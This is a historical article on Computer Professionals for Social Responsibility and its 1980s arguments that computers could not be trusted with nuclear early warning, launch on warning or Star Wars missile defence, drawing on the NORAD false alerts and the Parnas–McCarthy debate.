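# The CPSR Newsletter and 1980s critiques of computers in nuclear warfare

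## The organisation, its newsletter and the weapons programmes it opposed

*The CPSR Newsletter* was the quarterly of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a US membership organisation that grew out of conversations among computer scientists in Palo Alto, California, in 1981. The first issue came out in 1983. Its writers argued that large computer systems fail in ways their designers do not foresee, and that no government should therefore depend on them to judge whether a nuclear attack has begun, to run a missile shield, or to direct weapons by artificial intelligence. CPSR's members made the same case in public debates and in journals, magazines and a book, where several of their best-known pieces appeared.

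An early warning system is the chain of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects a missile attack and reports it. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when this system reports an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Under that policy, a false alert could start a war.

President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon known as Star Wars, in March 1983. It was a research programme for a defence that would shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. CPSR taught its speakers to call it "an armed early warning system", since the computers would have to act on a warning as well as pass it on. The Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI) was a separate programme sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which set it out in *Strategic Computing*, a plan dated 28 October 1983. SCI paid for work on artificial intelligence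 and faster computers, initially for three military uses: a self-driving vehicle, a "pilot's associate", and a system to help manage the battles of an aircraft carrier group. In *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020), a history of CPSR's first decade, Finn and DuPont put the cost of SDI at $22 billion over eight years and that of SCI at $1 billion over ten.

### From a mailing list to an organisation

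CPSR is slightly older than both programmes. In October 1981 Severo Ornstein, a hardware engineer at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), sent a message round the laboratory about the risk of nuclear war and announced an electronic discussion group. He had worked early in his career on SAGE, the computerised air defence system of the 1950s, and later on the hardware of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Ornstein (2002), in *Computing in the Middle Ages*, recalls that after Reagan's election he began to fear for his life, and that remarks by Alexander Haig finally moved him to write. (He calls Haig the Secretary of Defense; Haig was Secretary of State.)

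In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2016), Ornstein said that his colleagues never talked politics at work and that his message divided them at once. Some agreed with him, some told him the subject had no business in the office, and others answered that the country had to be strong. Still, PARC was an unusually safe place to send such a message. Military money dominated American computer science, and Xerox's laboratory was one of the few where a researcher could do first-rate work without pressure to apply to DARPA. Finn and DuPont found that managers there neither supported the activism nor threatened anyone over it.

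Researchers and graduate students from nearby Stanford joined the discussion. The group chose its name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982, and in early 1983 it registered as a non-profit organisation and opened an office. Later accounts sometimes confuse the order of events. When Doug Schuler announced the end of CPSR in the Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, he wrote that it started in 1981 to question SCI, which DARPA did not propose until two years later. The group was originally concerned with nuclear war in general, and SDI and SCI then gave the young organisation two large, specific programmes to oppose.

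Ornstein and his wife Laura Gould, a computer scientist who also worked at PARC, ran CPSR through its first years. They had planned to move to Europe but stayed because they could find nobody else to keep it going. Brian Cantwell Smith, also of PARC, was the first president. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at PARC, directed the Palo Alto chapter with John Larson. Terry Winograd, a Stanford professor known for early work on getting computers to understand English, had belonged to an older group called Computer People for Peace and was president of CPSR by 1989. Gary Chapman, the first executive director, had been a medic in the US Army's Special Forces. Schuler dates Chapman's tenure from 1985 to 1992, while Finn and DuPont say it lasted six years.

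CPSR's founders modelled it on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' organisation of the 1960s that opposed nuclear war. Like the doctors, they took a moral position while speaking as experts, and they organised in local chapters. The Palo Alto chapter set the national agenda at first. Ornstein later thought the chapters may have been a mistake. Doctors live everywhere, but computer researchers clustered around San Francisco Bay and Boston, and he questioned in an interview whether there had been anyone to recruit in Montana.

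Because CPSR was a non-profit, its guidelines made education its main activity and barred it from introducing legislation or lobbying for particular bills. Members could explain publicly why they expected missile defence software to fail, but CPSR could not campaign for a bill to cut the programme's budget. So it trained speakers, sent a slide show about computers and war around the country, and arranged public debates.

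### The newsletter

The newsletter's issues were dated by season. Volume 3, number 4 is dated Fall 1985 and volume 4, number 1 is dated Winter 1986, which fits a quarterly schedule. Finn and DuPont say that publication began in early 1983, but the first issue they cite is dated Summer 1983. Stanford and the Charles Babbage Institute in Minnesota both hold paper copies, and the folder list in Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records M1633* (2019) includes an issue from as late as Fall 1998. Complete issues from the 1980s are hard to find online, so most of what a reader can easily learn about their contents comes from the articles cited by Finn and DuPont, who worked in both archives. It is also hard to establish who edited each issue, though Chapman and Ornstein seem to have been deciding what went in by the middle of the decade.

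The first issue, like later ones, combined reflection on the organisation's purpose with news of how the profession was treating it. Suchman and Larson wrote "Lessons Learned", about running the Palo Alto chapter. Gould reported that the National Computer Conference, a major event for the profession, had refused CPSR a booth. In volume 1, number 2, when the organisation was a few months old, Peter Hubbard of the San Jose chapter complained in a letter that members were drifting away from "the nuclear issue" and asked the editors to say what the focus was.

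Longer articles analysed military programmes. Winograd examined DARPA's SCI proposal on the front page of volume 2, number 1 (Winter 1984), within months of the plan's release, and discussed military funding for computer science in the next issue. Volume 3, number 4 (Fall 1985) opened with Jonathan Jacky's report on a debate at MIT, where four prominent computer scientists argued over whether anyone could build the computing that SDI needed. Jacky (2023) notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a list of his writings from those years, that his report includes more of what the speakers said and how the audience reacted than the national press coverage did. Volume 4, number 2 (Spring 1986) opened with "Why I Won't Work on SDI" by David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from an SDI advisory panel the year before. The newsletter also advertised his technical reports,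 which CPSR sold.

Chapman wrote for it as well, and Schuler quotes a warning from his newsletter articles that "automating our ignorance of how to cope with war" would bring only more disaster. That is blunter than most of what CPSR members published elsewhere, where they were addressing people who had not already joined. Alan Borning's study of false missile warnings came out in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American society of computer scientists. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published their assessment of SCI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Jacky's first attack on SDI software ran in *The Atlantic* in June 1985, and in 1987 Chapman and David Bellin edited a book, *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?*

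### Wrong, or unworkable?

From the start, the founders had argued about the question in that book's title. In the summer of 1982, while the group was still choosing its name, members discussed by email how to object to the military use of computers, with Suchman often leading the exchanges. They could say that building such systems was wrong, a political and moral claim, or say only that the systems would not work. Others in the group asked what had made the physicians effective, and whether purely technical expertise could serve a political end.

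Smith strongly favoured technical arguments, particularly about the limits of what computers can do. Yet the general statement he circulated that October, after much debate at meetings, also contains plenty of moral argument. Its signatories "deplore" the use of their skills to build weapons that add more to the common peril than to security. By the first newsletter, Suchman and Larson were describing something like a separation between the two. Members were to discuss "the underlying morality of technologies designed for global warfare" at chapter meetings and, in public, to "comment specifically on the role that computers play" in nuclear weapons and strategy.

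In public, then, the technical argument won out, partly because it was the one subject on which CPSR's members knew more than their audience. A physicist or a bishop could say that nuclear war was wrong with at least as much authority as a programmer, and many did, but few could explain why a large program will still contain errors after years of testing. Finn and DuPont think CPSR stood out among anti-nuclear groups because it questioned whether the machinery was reliable. They add that its members gained credibility by speaking against their own interests, since the programmes they criticised were a rich source of research money and some members lost opportunities by speaking out.

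The technical argument also required less agreement among those who joined. CPSR never made shared politics a condition of joining, and the replies to Ornstein's first message had shown how little political common ground there was. The clearest example is Parnas, who did not accept all of CPSR's objections to computers in nuclear weapons work but became an ally because he thought SDI's software could not be made trustworthy. Explaining what computers can and cannot do also fits comfortably within the rules for an educational charity, whereas a campaign against the arms race might not.

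Arguing that a weapon will not work leaves open whether it would be acceptable if it did. A general who accepted the whole technical case could reasonably conclude that he needed a bigger budget for testing. CPSR's writers usually filled this gap with the moral premise that a system that may behave in unforeseen ways should not make decisions where a mistake could kill millions. People of almost any politics could accept that premise, and most of the dispute moved to the factual question of how unreliable the computers were.

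Other computer scientists saw their responsibilities quite differently. In 1984 John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who coined the term "artificial intelligence", drafted a short statement proposing an organisation that "we might call" Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. CPSR, based nearby, had already been using that name for two years. *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (McCarthy, 1984) doesn't mention the existing group, weapons or war. McCarthy wrote that the profession has a duty to recognise and help realise the many opportunities computers offer to improve society. In his view, organisations tended to use computers to do their old work more cheaply and with less skilled staff, and seldom thought about how employees, customers or students might benefit. He blamed the public sector and the universities most, because the lack of competition or any threat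 of bankruptcy allowed them to be complacent.

The draft is unfinished and ends in notes. One proposes replacing forgeable paper credentials with databases, so that anyone with a bogus medical degree would have to match the recorded age, sex, eye colour and perhaps fingerprints of a real graduate. Another says only "Dialnet", a scheme for linking computers over ordinary telephone lines. It is hard to tell whether McCarthy was seriously planning a rival body or making a point at his neighbours' expense, but the point holds up either way. If computer professionals are responsible for the harm their machines do, they are presumably also responsible for the benefits they fail to deliver, and in the early 1980s CPSR had much less to say about those. But McCarthy's draft does not address the question that troubled Ornstein, of what an expert should do on seeing a government about to trust a computer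 with something it cannot safely do. His identity database also shows how far his idea of professional responsibility was from CPSR's. Within five years CPSR was publishing a report that criticised the FBI's national crime database as a threat to privacy and too unreliable.

### After the Cold War

CPSR peaked in 1988–89, with 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members. Ornstein believed that the fall of the Berlin Wall removed the sense of immediate danger that had held the organisation together. Foundation money had also dried up, and by 1991 membership had fallen to 2,100. The newsletter had been running articles on privacy and civil liberties since 1986, at first mostly because good ones kept arriving, according to Chapman. In 1990 the new Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned for civil liberties online, gave CPSR $275,000 for work in that field, the largest donation CPSR ever received.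 The Fall 1990 issue consisted largely of the foundation's material. Some founders were uneasy, for a reason that went back to 1982. Winograd objected that lawyers were now doing most of the work and that their arguments were "legal and social ones, not technical ones", and Ornstein doubted that CPSR's expertise qualified it to speak on most of these problems. Meanwhile, the Washington office lobbied officials directly, often successfully. Membership fell to 1,800 by 1995, even as CPSR spread abroad. According to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025), it had local branches in at least 30 countries during the 1990s. CPSR dissolved in May 2013.

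## False missile warnings and the danger of launching on warning

Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made the fullest case that a false warning could lead to nuclear war. His work grew partly out of a graduate seminar in his department in autumn 1982, Computer Reliability and Nuclear War. A congress of the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War heard an early version, and the physicians printed parts of it in October 1984. The cover of the magazine *Computers and People* (1985) lists another version. The full article, *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning 1987), appeared in the February issue of *Communications of the ACM*, and a shorter version later appeared in the book *Breakthrough*. There is no sign that the CPSR newsletter ran any of these, though Ornstein, Gould, Chapman and other CPSR members helped him. CPSR's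 chapter in Madison, Wisconsin, covered similar ground in a paper for a 1983 symposium on the medical consequences of nuclear war.

Borning argued that neither superpower could responsibly adopt weapons and policies that assume the warning computers never fail. But he also thought the widely discussed false alerts had come nowhere near starting a war, so his argument had to rest on more than the alerts themselves.

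### The alerts of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, analysed data from satellites and radars and sent the results to other command posts. The main ones were at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) near Omaha, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to check that the lines were open. These had the same form as a real attack message, but with a zero for the number of missiles. The designers had included none of the standard checks for detecting changes to a message in transit.

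Early on 3 June 1980 a type 74175 chip failed in the computer that assembled these messages, and some of the zeros turned into other numbers. At 1:26 a.m. in Omaha, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, but SAC's duty controller still sent about 100 B-52 crews to their aircraft to start the engines, so they could get away before any warheads landed. The screens cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. Next the Pentagon's displays showed submarine-launched missiles. Land-based missile crews went on higher alert while the duty officers at the three posts conferred. By Borning's account they cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds.

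Most of this account comes from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), which Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote for the Armed Services Committee. Borning writes that the chip filled the field with random digits, but Hart and Goldwater found that it replaced zeros with 2s at random places, in messages to random command posts. In both versions, the numbers made no sense as an attack, which helped the officers recognize the false alarm. The sensors had reported no launches, the displays followed no logical sequence, and the command posts were seeing different data.

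Hart and Goldwater also describe weaknesses that had little to do with the chip. Nobody at NORAD could see what NORAD was transmitting. SAC's controller had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, without first checking it against the data that SAC received directly from some of the sensors. An airborne command post in Hawaii took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way.

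NORAD kept the equipment in the same configuration, hoping to see the fault again. It recurred three days later, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. Afterwards NORAD changed the filler messages so that they no longer resembled an attack, gave its own staff a display of what went out, and added programs to trace each message. SAC's controller was now to compare the two sources of data first, under most conditions. All of these were cheap and fairly obvious improvements. A third false alert in May or June 1980 stayed secret for much longer. It came to light through a memorandum to President Carter, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes, and its details are still classified. (The Archive is a research institute that publishes declassified documents.)

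Someone caused the alert of 9 November 1979 by loading a test tape of a simulated Soviet attack into a NORAD computer that was mistakenly connected to the live warning system. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews under the Great Plains strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch. Ten fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada during the six-minute alert.

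NORAD held 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate odd sensor readings or changes to the sensors. That total mostly reflects the normal operation of a sensitive system, though critics sometimes quoted it as a count of false alerts. Another 147 conferences dealt with possible threats to North America. Only four incidents reached the next level, the Threat Assessment Conference. They were caused by the test tape, the chip, a falling rocket body that a radar misidentified as a missile, and a real Soviet training launch from the Kuril Islands. No incident had ever reached the last level, the Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president.

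Some activists thought recent errors had nearly led to nuclear war. In *'Launch On Warning'*, published in the magazine *Science for the People*, Schaefer wrote that they "came dangerously close" to setting off a chain of events leading to one. Borning and the senators disagreed. People had to judge the evidence before anyone could launch, and the procedures gave them enough time to notice a computer error. NORAD also required confirmation from a second, independent kind of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars detect the missile itself, so the chance that both would falsely report the same attack was very small.

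### When one alert sets off another

Borning worried more about the military preparations the chip had triggered. Soviet intelligence could have detected some of them, and Soviet commanders could have raised their own readiness in response. American sensors would then have detected a real change in Soviet activity. The Pentagon stated that it saw no discernible rise in Soviet readiness on 3 June. But when reporters asked Thomas Ross, an assistant secretary of defense, about the general danger of escalating responses, he answered, "I'm going to duck that question."

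Because each side reacted to the other so quickly, Borning proposed treating the American and Soviet forces as a single system. He thought this system had enough human checks to absorb one error, or even a few, in quiet times. In a crisis, the two halves become more tightly coupled. Both are already on alert and watching each other for signs of attack, and an officer who sees missiles on a screen is less ready to blame the computer. Further errors may also appear while people are still dealing with the first. The senators had noticed "an air of confusion" even on an ordinary night in June, after the controllers knew the data were wrong.

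He cited as precedents the alerts and mobilisations of the European powers in 1914, which reinforced one another, and an example that the political scientist Paul Bracken had drawn from the Suez crisis. On the night of 5 November 1956, American headquarters in Europe received four reports: unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that together the reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which then meant one massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had come down with mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

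Engineers usually learn to trust a complex system by using it for a long time in the conditions it was built for. In 1960, for example, NORAD's staff discovered that its radar in Greenland reported the rising moon as a Soviet attack. Ordinary use exposed the error because the moon rises often. As far as anyone outside government knew, the American and Soviet warning systems had never operated with both sides on high alert, and no one could responsibly test them that way. Even simple procedures could go unpracticed. The journalist Daniel Ford asked the general in charge of NORAD's combat operations to demonstrate the special telephone to the Pentagon. When the general picked it up, nothing happened. He explained that he hadn't known he had to dial 0 for the operator. Ashton Carter (1985), a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote in *Scientific American* of the "unsettling suggestion"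 that some uncertainty about nuclear war would remain however good the equipment and training.

This part of Borning's argument is the most important and has the least direct evidence. The false alerts he could document happened in fairly calm periods, and the alarming night in 1956 passed without an attack. He acknowledged this, and tried to show only that there was considerable doubt whether anyone could make the systems reliable enough, not that they would fail. Given the possible consequences of a failure, he thought those who wanted to rely on the computers had to meet a higher standard than for any other machine. Readers who think the burden of proof lies with the critics will find him less convincing.

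### Thirty minutes or twelve

Launch on warning would take away the time that people used to catch the errors of 1979 and 1980. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. Satellites detect the launch almost at once, and computers deliver the processed data within minutes. The radars that provide the second check pick up the missile within 15 minutes, about halfway through its flight. A country prepared to absorb the attack can delay its decision for as long as its command system survives. A country that wants to launch its own missiles before the attack arrives has roughly the remaining 15 minutes for officers to evaluate the warning, for the president to decide and for the order to reach the silos.

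NATO's Pershing II missiles, which began arriving in West Germany in 1983, could hit Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less. The test-tape alert of 1979 lasted six minutes, half that time. Experts disputed whether the Pershings could reach the command centres around Moscow, and submarines had been able to strike the Soviet Union at short notice since the 1960s. Borning thought the combination of a short flight and great accuracy was new. The Pershing II reportedly landed within about 30 metres of its target, compared with 1,300 metres for the old American Titan II.

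Missile accuracy was also the reason for considering launch on warning. Once missiles could destroy hardened silos, a country under attack could lose its land-based missiles unless it launched them before the enemy's warheads arrived. The Soviet Union was under more pressure to do this because it kept a larger share of its weapons on land. Its officials threatened to adopt launch on warning in response to the Pershings, though the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, denied in March 1983 that they were adopting it.

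American officials were deliberately vague about whether they would launch on warning. General Ellis of SAC testified that the country must keep the option because an enemy could never be sure it would not be used. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, went further and told Congress that "we are operationally geared for launch on warning". Documents released later support much of this. The National Security Archive (2019) published a 1979 memorandum in which William Odom, a military officer on the White House national security staff, objected to a launch-under-attack option that had recently entered the nuclear war plan. Odom thought the warning systems weren't good enough for it, much the same conclusion that CPSR reached a few years later. The Archive also published a directive by President Reagan that kept launch on warning as a way to leave Moscow "uncertain".

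Blair's long-term goal was instead to withhold any authority to retaliate for 24 hours after an attack. Submarines would easily survive that long, but it was less certain that anyone could still send them an order. Some analysts believed that a strike on command posts and communications could prevent retaliation altogether. This is the best reason for acting fast, and Borning had no technical answer to it. He thought the pressure to launch on warning came from depending on missiles and command posts at fixed, known places, and that the remedy had to be political.

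### Garwin's calculation

Richard Garwin, a physicist and defence consultant, tried to show in 1979 that launching under attack could be safe. He proposed a system that the government would enable only if American submarines became vulnerable. If infrared satellites detected a massive attack, about 50 Minuteman missiles would take off unarmed, and an encrypted command would arm them in flight. National leaders would decide only whether a massive attack was really under way.

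Garwin then estimated the risk that random electrical noise would imitate the secret launch code. He assumed a 20-digit code, with 10²⁰ possible codes, and a silo that receives 1,000 random signals a minute, though he expected fewer than one such signal a year in practice.

- A thousand signals a minute is about 5.3 × 10⁸ a year.
- The chance that one of them matches the code is 5.3 × 10⁸ ÷ 10²⁰, or about 5.3 × 10⁻¹² a year. That is one accidental launch in 190 billion years.
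- Someone with 35 years left to live therefore has a chance of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of dying this way, if a launch kills everybody. Such a death would come, on average, 17.5 years early.
- Multiplying the two gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ years, or about a tenth of a second of lost life.

Garwin's own figure was less than 0.1 seconds, and his actual design required two codes, which makes such an accident even less likely.

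Borning called the arithmetic "correct in a narrow sense" but most misleading, because it leaves out everything else that might go wrong. Nobody had ever come close to launching a missile by guessing a code. The errors in 1979 and 1980 were false warnings, and leaders who believe a false warning will send the correct code themselves. Garwin's plan also relied on satellites without waiting for radar, the second kind of sensor. Soviet commanders who saw 50 missiles approaching could not have known that the warheads were unarmed, so they might well have fired back.

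Garwin made some allowance for false warnings by proposing to launch only 50 missiles, unarmed, in case the sensors were wrong. But he did not estimate how often that would happen, and he probably could not have. The chance of matching a random code can be calculated from the code's length, but nobody can calculate the chance that an operator will load the wrong tape. The figure of a tenth of a second therefore covers only the best-understood and least worrying part of the system.

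### Johnson against the Secretary of Defense

Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, took the argument to court after the United States deployed cruise missiles in his home town. On 29 February 1984, with CPSR's advice and endorsement, he sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger without a lawyer. Neumann (1985) published the text of the complaint in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an electronic digest he moderated. Johnson argued that launch on warning left too little time for competent human judgment. He said the policy was unconstitutional in peacetime because it in effect gave a computer Congress's power to declare war and the president's power to command the forces.

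The district court dismissed the suit that July, and Johnson appealed. *Clifford Johnson v. Caspar Weinberger* (1985) records the Ninth Circuit hearing, at which the government's lawyer hardly defended the policy. He said the issue was whether a court should consider it at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. One judge said the fear behind the case was that the country might respond to an attack that wasn't happening, and so start the war. A judge also remarked that the ability to respond would itself be a powerful deterrent. When the judges pressed Johnson's lawyer on whether the capability already existed, she conceded that the complaint might need amending to allege it clearly.

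A later suit did allege that Weinberger was already operating such a capability. The district court dismissed this one as a political question, one for the elected branches. In *Clifford J. Johnson v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger* (1988), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground, that Johnson lacked standing to sue because the injury he feared was hypothetical and everyone else shared it equally. The court added that his "professional insight" into how launch on warning operated was irrelevant. CPSR's members had built their public role on that kind of insight. No judge ruled on whether the computers were safe or the policy lawful.

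### September 1983 and after

Borning wrote that he could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had failed as the American ones had. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that on 26 September 1983, newly operational Soviet satellites falsely reported a handful of American missiles because their sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and told his superiors so. The public did not learn of the incident until the 1990s.

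The alarm came 25 days after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, an incident Borning had cited as a sign of trouble in Soviet command and control. A new system had met a condition its designers had not allowed for, at a moment of high tension and with only minutes to decide, which is very close to the combination Borning feared. The false alarm also counts against Garwin's willingness to rely on satellites alone, although he wanted several of them to agree, and American satellites detected launches by a different method. Borning expected officers to be less ready to dismiss a warning in a tense period, but Petrov dismissed this one. His decision doesn't show that another officer would have done the same.

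Tensions eased after the Cold War, but the systems for launching on warning remained. By 2000, Forden and colleagues were warning that Russia's radars and satellites were breaking down, raising the risk of accidental war. George W. Bush, quoted by the National Security Archive, called the capability for quick launch an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation" and thought that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks.

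More recently the argument has turned to artificial intelligence. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* makes a case similar to Borning's: nuclear command should exclude AI, because engineers cannot give adequate assurance of how it will behave, and should use as little software of any kind as possible. The paper says it is doubtful that the Pentagon will accept such restraint. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that commitment would still allow a president to order a launch ten minutes into a false warning.

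## Why critics said Star Wars software could not be trusted

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) wrote that SDI's software would have to detect the launch, work out where each missile was heading, tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons, control the weapons and judge whether each shot had worked. The best time to hit a missile is while its engines are burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. That phase lasts only a few minutes, so weapons in orbit would have had to start firing within a minute or two of a detected launch.

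In 1984 a Pentagon study chaired by James Fletcher estimated that the software would need 6 to 10 million lines of code. An Air Force laboratory later put the figure at 24.61 million, which SDI's own computing advisers mentioned with contempt. Critics often quoted such estimates, but Parnas told an audience at MIT that his argument did not depend on the software's size. He doubted that anyone could know before a nuclear war whether the software was correct.

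### What a proof leaves out

Somebody has to specify what a program should do in every circumstance it will meet. When the rising moon set off a false alarm at the Greenland radar in 1960, the warning system reported a Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. According to Borning, the people who specified the system had not thought of the moon. The officers who assessed the warning doubted it partly because Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York.

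In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) used the incident to explain how little a mathematical proof can guarantee about such a system. Smith, CPSR's first president, wrote the paper for a physicians' congress in Budapest, and the journal *Computers and Society* published it. The Defense Department had been spending millions of dollars on program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

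In one of his examples, a program must find two numbers, A and B, whose product is a given number C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the specification did not exclude 1. If the programmer rules out 1, the next version may return −1 and −14.

Some mistakes show up as soon as someone runs the program. Mistakes in a warning system are harder to find, because its designers work from a simplified model of the world and have to guess which details matter. In 1960 the model included missiles but left out the moon. A proof compares the program with the specification, and both depend on the same model, so the designers could have completed a proof without noticing the omission. Smith wanted his colleagues to call what such a proof shows "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

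Even careful designers leave gaps in a specification. To illustrate this, Smith asked his listeners to imagine writing a contract for a refrigerator. The buyer would specify the temperature, the power and the price, but probably wouldn't think to forbid the refrigerator from flinging out projectiles when the door opens. A human supplier fills such gaps with common sense, which the computers of the time lacked. Smith accepted that every engineer works from an incomplete model and that most refrigerators are fine. Like Borning, he thought that trust in a program comes mainly from long use in conditions where failures can be tolerated.

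### Faults that only use reveals

Engineers often protect a system by duplicating its parts, but the software that coordinates the duplicates can go wrong too. The first space shuttle had four main computers running the same program and a fifth running a different one as a backup. While correcting a timing fault, programmers introduced a 1-in-67 chance that the computers would be out of sync when switched on. This happened and delayed the first launch at the last minute. Borning pointed out that the problem came both from the duplication meant to make the shuttle reliable and from a repair. He also cited an estimate that 20 to 50 percent of repairs to programs introduce a new error.

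People normally find such faults by using the program. Parnas described programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A missile defence would get no such use before its first real test, a nuclear attack. The war might be over in an hour or so, leaving no time to fix any faults.

Some simple arithmetic, which is only an illustration and not part of the critics' case, gives an idea of how much testing a high standard requires. If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want confidence c that the failure rate is below p need enough trials to bring that chance down to 1 − c:

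n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

It takes about 4,600 trials in a row without a failure to be 99 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. Even 90 percent confidence that it fails less than once in ten takes 22. Each trial would have to resemble a real attack, and nobody could stage such a trial for SDI. Soviet commanders would also choose the conditions of a real attack, and they might well choose ones that the testers had left out.

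### Parnas and his eight essays

Parnas had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft when, in May 1985, the SDI organisation asked him to join its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, at $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June and enclosed eight short essays, almost entirely about engineering, which *American Scientist* published in full and *Communications of the ACM* reprinted. He stressed that he had no objection to weapons development in general. Two years later, in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he told *Peace Magazine* that he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country but would not rule out other weapons. By then he was also calling SDI dangerous because it would stimulate the building of more nuclear weapons.

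Critics argued that software is harder to test than other engineered products. A slightly heavier load bends a bridge slightly more, so a few tests reveal a lot about how the bridge will behave under the loads in between. But changing one digit can send a program down an entirely different path, and a large program has far too many states for anyone to test them all. Computer chips also have many states, but they consist largely of repeated small circuits, and engineers can test one of those exhaustively.

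SDI's programmers would also have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviets could change on the day of battle. Nobody could predict which computers and communication links would survive. Some existing programs could keep running through breakdowns, but Parnas had seen this succeed only when the failures were rare, independent and of a known kind, there was spare computing power, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

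Parnas then considered methods that might make the software reliable. Since the late 1970s he had led a Navy project to rewrite an aircraft program using the best academic methods. It should have taken two to four years and was still unfinished. The methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and they depended on experience with similar systems, which nobody had for SDI. According to a magazine article quoted in Neumann's digest, Major Simon Worden of the SDI office expected artificial intelligence to write and debug the software. Parnas answered that a machine that wrote software would still need a correct specification. He also expected little from expert systems, since no human expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. The proofs of program correctness he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and he distrusted long proofs that only their author had read.

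"I am not a modest man," David Parnas wrote, but he admitted that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted. He did not expect another 20 years of research to change that. This forecast rested on his experience, and it was easier to dispute than his point that nobody could test the system realistically.

Jacky's *Atlantic* article, "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute", had introduced magazine readers to the subject shortly before. Jacky believes it was the first piece in a popular publication to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI. That December, Herbert Lin's *Scientific American* article, "The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense", warned more cautiously that reliable software "may be impossible".

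### McCarthy and the telephone network

John McCarthy thought the critics were claiming an authority that computer science did not give them. In a draft letter of 31 July 1985, McCarthy (1985) compared SDI with the program that ran AT&T's electronic telephone exchanges. He wrote that the telephone program had 50 million lines and 14,000 interconnections, against an estimated 4,500 for SDI, and had worked well from the moment AT&T switched it on. (A draft paragraph in his notes, *Computing for SDI* (1985), makes the telephone program only about as long as SDI's, so the 50 million figure is doubtful.) He proposed that programmers check software they could not test in battle by proving parts of it correct, with a computer checking the proofs, and by simulating battles more complex and stressful than a real attack.

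McCarthy's draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) adds that no principle of computer science limits how many correct lines people can write. He was right, and some critics had claimed too much. The draft quotes the computer scientist Anthony Ralston, who saw no prospect of anyone writing 10 million correct lines in the foreseeable future. But Parnas had made a weaker claim. He replied in Neumann's digest that people might write a correct program and still be unable to know with confidence that it met its specification, or that the specification was the right one. Parnas also remarked on McCarthy's admission, on a Stanford bulletin board, that he was not familiar with the software engineering literature.

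Contributors to the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985) also argued about the telephone comparison. Barry Shein of Boston University had a friend who worked on Bell's software and had many stories of its failures. Callers who lost a connection simply redialled, so few people noticed how many others had been cut off. Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto thought the worldwide network was far more complex than anything else ever built, though he did not insist that the experience applied to SDI. If he was right, size alone cannot have made SDI impossible. But the telephone companies had developed their network through decades of daily use, and no enemy was trying to defeat it.

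Smith objected that simulation cannot show whether a program's model fits the world, because engineers build the simulator from the same kind of model. Thompson made the same point in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an article written with the group Computing and Social Responsibility. Designers who leave the moon out of the specification will also leave it out of the simulation. Simulation can still catch many ordinary errors. Having a separate team build the simulator would probably catch more, but that team would also have to guess at Soviet tactics.

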